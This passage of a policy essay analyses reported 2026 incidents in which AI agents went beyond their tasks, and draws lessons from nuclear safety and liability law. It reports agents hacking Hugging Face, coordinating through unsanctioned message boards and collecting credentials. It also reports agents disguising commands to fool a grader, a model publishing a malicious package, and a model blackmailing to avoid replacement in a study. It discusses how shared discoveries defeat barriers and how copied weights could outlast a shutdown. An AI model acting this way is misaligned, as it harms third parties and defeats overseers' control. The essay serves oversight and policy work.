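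Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the results to be useful and were generally inclined to help other agents. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then noted that its goal was still a solution. The transcripts contradict early accounts suggesting that the agents had not understood what they were doing, such as a July report that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was only completing a task (Fortune, 2026).

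The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) objects to saying that the agents "wanted" anything, noting that a virus also does complex, coordinated damage without feelings. The warning is fair, but it makes lawmakers' problem harder. If the people involved intended no harm and the program cannot have a guilty mind, a rule that depends on intent applies to nobody. Governments still need such rules for people who misuse AI on purpose, but they must also add rules that apply regardless of intent.

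Governments already warn rivals about accidents. AI agents make these warnings more valuable, because a government that finds a foreign company's agent in a hospital network can't easily tell an accident from an attack.

### What stayed in place

Nuclear inspectors assume that material which has not moved is not doing harm somewhere else. Inspectors who accurately counted every OpenAI chip during the Hugging Face attack would have found nothing unusual, because the agents caused damage at a distance without moving any hardware. To know what agents are doing, inspectors also need records of the data passing between a data centre and the outside world. AISI discovered its own incident this way, when a security system detected unusual data leaving a test machine.

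The models themselves may not have moved either. Anthropic reports that none of its models copied itself elsewhere, and AISI's agents did not try to break out of their test environment. This made them much easier to stop. AISI shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert. The attack on Hugging Face had subsided by 13 July, partly because many of the agents' runs had ended. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, eight days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

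An agent that copied its weights to rented computers could keep running after its developer switched off the original. It would still need chips, so companies that rent out computing power would need a way to recognise and cut off an unauthorised copy.

### Barriers against something that searches

Reactor engineers give each barrier a failure rate and already allow for common-cause failure. AI agents that communicate create a harder problem, because one agent's lucky discovery can become a shared cause of failure.

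If 1,000 agents each have a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way past a barrier, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63% (1 − 0.999^1000). On average, only one gets through if the agents can't communicate, but all 1,000 may get through if a successful agent can tell the others how.

With a second barrier of the same strength, an agent working alone has a one in a million chance of passing both, so the chance that any of the 1,000 does so is about 0.1%. If the agents share what they learn, the chance rises to about 40% (0.63 × 0.63). A risk assessment that ignored communication would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 400.

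The Hugging Face agents shared discoveries and divided up the work. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. But the agents were far from perfectly organised, and some ignored requests to stop interfering with others' work.

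Repairing a barrier also provided less protection than it would in a reactor. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the internal service that agents had been misusing, which wiped an earlier message board. Agents had created a new board by 8 July, the day the evaluation restarted.

The test attacks in a safety case should therefore use attackers that are as capable and numerous as the agents the barrier must contain, and that are free to cooperate. Developers should treat any unplanned communication between agents as a containment failure, even if the messages look harmless. The first note on OpenAI's earlier board, on 12 May, for example, was a request for a missing file.

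Records can fail in the same way. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed, an agent disguised tool commands as something else. The disguises were small experiments, and in the cases the investigators saw, agents were trying to fool the automatic grader, not people. Press reports that agents falsified logs to hide the attack therefore exaggerate what happened, but the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler changes.

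They also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. They noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have detected any. Plutonium cannot alter an inspector's camera footage, but an AI agent might alter the records used to monitor it. Developers therefore need to keep those records where agents cannot reach them and have people or unrelated models check them.

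### Tests that a model can recognise

Safety tests predict a model's later behaviour only if it behaves the same way outside them. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes this doubtful.

Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, which means it would rate a random test example as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents than on ordinary chats.

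A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Opus 4 a fictional job in which it could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive, and asked it to consider whether the situation was a test. The model chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test.

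If that model recognised four tests out of five, testers would see blackmail in about 16% of runs (0.8 × 6.5% + 0.2 × 55.1%), less than a third of the rate in situations it took to be real. The scenario was artificial, and the comparison doesn't prove that the model's conclusion about whether it was being tested caused its choice. Schoen and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence of causation in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They altered how aware OpenAI's models were of being tested and found that less awareness led to more covert misbehaviour.

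In Anthropic's incidents, models made the opposite mistake and took the real world for a test. Before Mythos 5 published its malicious package, it wrote that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026. An older model, Opus 4.7, eventually recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, but it did not stop any of them for that reason. A newer research model also recognised that its target was real, and it stopped. Anthropic thinks this may mean that more advanced models behave better, but acknowledges that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

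A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better than usual, as in the blackmail experiment, or worse, as in a hacking exercise where the task is to attack. Evaluators therefore don't know in which direction the test results are wrong, so they can't correct them with a safety factor like the one toxicologists use.

More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise, but a model that has met many realistic simulations also has less reason to believe that a real company is real. Instructions for testing agents should state clearly which systems are off limits, and testers should report what the model appeared to believe as well as what it did. Regulators should compare test results with monitoring of actual use, and give little weight to good behaviour in tests until monitoring confirms it.

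### Power, normal technology and loss of control

People who accept these facts still disagree about what they mean. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligent AI would give people, whether or not the AI goes rogue. Knowledge deep enough to produce great benefits also makes destructive technologies possible. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to both modern materials and nuclear weapons. There may be undiscovered "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple ways to kill most of humanity, and superintelligent AI could find them much faster than people would. Making one AI system refuse to help would not be enough, because armies and other developers would build systems without such limits.

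Nielsen concludes from this that some people wrongly dismiss the whole danger because they find rogue AI implausible. Nielsen also concludes that research on making AI follow its developers' wishes may do harm, because it speeds up progress towards dangerous capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to them.

He thinks the best counterargument is that institutions will respond to smaller problems along the way, as they did when the Montreal Protocol restricted chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. He answers that they may be too slow, as he also argues in his talk on fire safety. Neither side can prove its case in advance, since nobody knows whether a cheap recipe for ruin exists.

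Nielsen thinks the Hugging Face attack matters mostly because it shows what a malicious person could do with such a model. This lesson is important and supports controls on access. But loss of control, which he treats as a special case of the wider danger, calls for some different remedies. Cutting off a malicious customer, for example, could not have stopped the July attack, because no such customer was involved.

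Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, take a calmer view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology and rearrange their work around it. They also think people can control very capable AI by ordinary means, such as monitoring it and giving it access only to what it needs. Companies have good reason to keep important decisions from a system until it has proved reliable in less important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient than restrict AI to a few developers, since such restrictions concentrate power and create single points of failure.

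Much of the evidence from 2026 fits their account. Some ordinary precautions were missing, while others limited the damage. AISI had no system for watching the challenge as it ran, but a careful maintainer rejected the malicious code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble. In late May one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled an outage in July did not know how significant this was. The security company Recorded Future titled its analysis *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*.

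The incidents are harder to reconcile with the argument about gradual trust. Nobody had given these agents important decisions. They caused harm while their developers were still finding out what they could do, when a cautious company is supposed to be learning whether to trust them. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not slow what happens inside a developer's own data centre.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for the most pessimistic reading in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think training gives AI systems goals their developers did not choose and cannot inspect, and that a sufficiently capable system would resist correction because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody can switch the system off. Someone who holds this view could cite the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI calls a "warning shot". Some of the agents stopped working on their own tasks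 and began to collect access and credentials for the group.

Still, there is no good evidence that the agents had lasting goals of their own. They were pursuing a test score, and some sacrificed their own runs to help others pursue it, which a system that valued its own survival would not do. Anthropic likewise saw no sign of a model pursuing a private goal. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls what AISI saw "genie behavior", which fits the evidence well because the genie in a folk tale grants a wish in a way that nobody wanted.

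Giving an AI agent clearer instructions and letting it abandon tasks would help a great deal if it took requests too literally, like a genie, but very little if it were hiding its aims. Containment and shutdown help in both cases, so regulators can require them before anyone settles which one applies.

### Do misconfigured tests explain the incidents?

Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. Its models had false information about where they were, and the company thinks they believed it "arguably reasonably". A similar defence can be made for the agents in the other incidents. Before the incident at OpenAI, the company's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. AISI gave its agents open internet access and didn't tell them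 to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task.

This reply explains a lot, but not everything. ExploitGym's instructions limited the agents to the intended flaw, and the agents discussed that limit at length before trying to get round it. AISI found that agents took unsanctioned action even in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

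The test alone also doesn't easily explain the difference between models. In AISI's challenge, Mythos 5 acted outside the rules in 21% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. If the two models were equally likely to do so, a gap at least this large in that direction would appear by chance about 2% of the time. The true figure is probably higher because the runs were not independent; later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

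A faulty test and a model's tendency to overstep can both contribute to the same incident, and removing either might have prevented it. Customers will also set impossible tasks, forget to mention limits and give agents more access than they need. It would be useful to rerun AISI's challenge with correct prompts and explicit limits, on an imitation of the internet that the agents could not leave. If the models could not tell it was an imitation and took no unsanctioned actions in several thousand runs, the defence that the test was at fault would be largely right.

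Outsiders can't yet determine how much of the behaviour came from training. OpenAI reports that one training run rewarded agents for probing forbidden parts of their environment, and that they did so more and more often as the run went on. This is an example of selection during training. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to investigate training's role. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine such questions after serious incidents, including whether the developer's planned fixes address the root cause.

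Aviation has investigators of this kind, but none of the borrowed rules provides them for AI. The asteroid warning system comes closest, because separate groups check one another's calculations from the same data. A reporting rule for AI should therefore require developers to preserve the model as well as the transcripts, since OpenAI said that even its own researchers could no longer query the main model. On 30 September, Painter (2026) testified that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

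### Liability without fault

In most accident cases, a victim has to show that someone was careless, but under strict liability the victim only has to show that the defendant's activity caused the harm. Nuclear law uses strict liability because a reactor accident may involve dozens of suppliers and leave victims unable to prove who made the mistake.

The Paris and Vienna conventions on nuclear accidents hold only the plant's operator liable, even if a supplier was at fault. The operator must carry insurance or an equivalent guarantee, and the treaties allow governments to cap what it owes. The revised Paris Convention sets the minimum liability at €700 million for an ordinary nuclear installation. American law achieves a similar result less directly. The operator's insurance covers anyone who turns out to be liable, and after a serious accident the usual legal defences no longer apply.

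The American system dates from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. At the time, private insurers could offer only $60 million of coverage, so the government promised up to $500 million more. The industry has since taken over the government's share.

| Layer of American cover | Amount |
|---|---|
| Private insurance for each large power station | $500 million |
| Payment owed for each reactor in the country after a larger accident | Up to about $166 million |
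| Total for about 95 reactors | About $16 billion |

Every operator may have to pay for another's accident, so each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. After Three Mile Island, American operators set up a joint institute to inspect one another. Insurers paid about $71 million for that accident, well within the cover available. Compensation for Fukushima, by contrast, has passed ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times the ¥120 billion of cover that Japanese law required its operator to have. The government had to provide much of the money.

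Cristian Trout applies this model to AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), one of the works in Hatz's review. He proposes that developers of the most advanced models bear strict and exclusive liability, up to a limit, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. They would have to insure against that liability. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and press for stricter regulation, because a disaster would cost them money.

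This approach avoids most of the arguments about the 2026 incidents. Hugging Face would have to show only that OpenAI's agents caused its losses, not that the agents had intentions or that a manager should have noticed the signs in May. The organisations that Claude attacked would not have to find out whether Anthropic or Irregular was responsible for the misunderstanding. Trout's threshold might exclude these cases because the losses were far from catastrophic, so lawmakers would have to set it lower for break-ins by agents.

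AISI's tests raise the harder question of who should be liable. Nuclear law holds the operator liable and protects the reactor's designer, whereas Trout would hold the developer liable. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer is usually also the operator. But AISI was running other companies' models with some of their safeguards off. A law would have to name one party in advance, and the sensible choice is whoever sets the conditions of the run and can stop it. For published weights, that would be the user, who may be unable to pay damages. Lawmakers would then need to make the publisher liable too, which would discourage companies and others from publishing dangerous models and probably some harmless ones.

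Victims also need to know whose agent attacked them. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the break-in. Strict liability would give developers a reason to keep quiet about break-ins, so it has to come with a duty to report and a heavier penalty for concealment.

Liability works worst for the largest harms. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a one in 1,000 risk each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $100 million a year. That gives it a financial reason to account for only 1% of the risk, and insurance on the scale of the American nuclear pool would hardly change that. In a second paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes that the government charge developers a fee based on experts' estimates of such risks.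 The fee would give developers a reason to be careful before a disaster, though nobody has been able to measure the risks the experts would be estimating.

The nuclear rule of strict liability with compulsory insurance can apply to AI agents if the law defines the operator as whoever controls a run and requires that operator to keep records that can trace an agent's actions. The rule should cover tests as well as public use. It can't replace the power to refuse a dangerous training run, because a catastrophe could leave nobody able to pay compensation. If insurers began to charge much less to developers with better containment, that would be good evidence that the rule was improving safety. The rule would fail if agents began to run on computers that no identifiable person controlled, because there would be no operator to hold liable.
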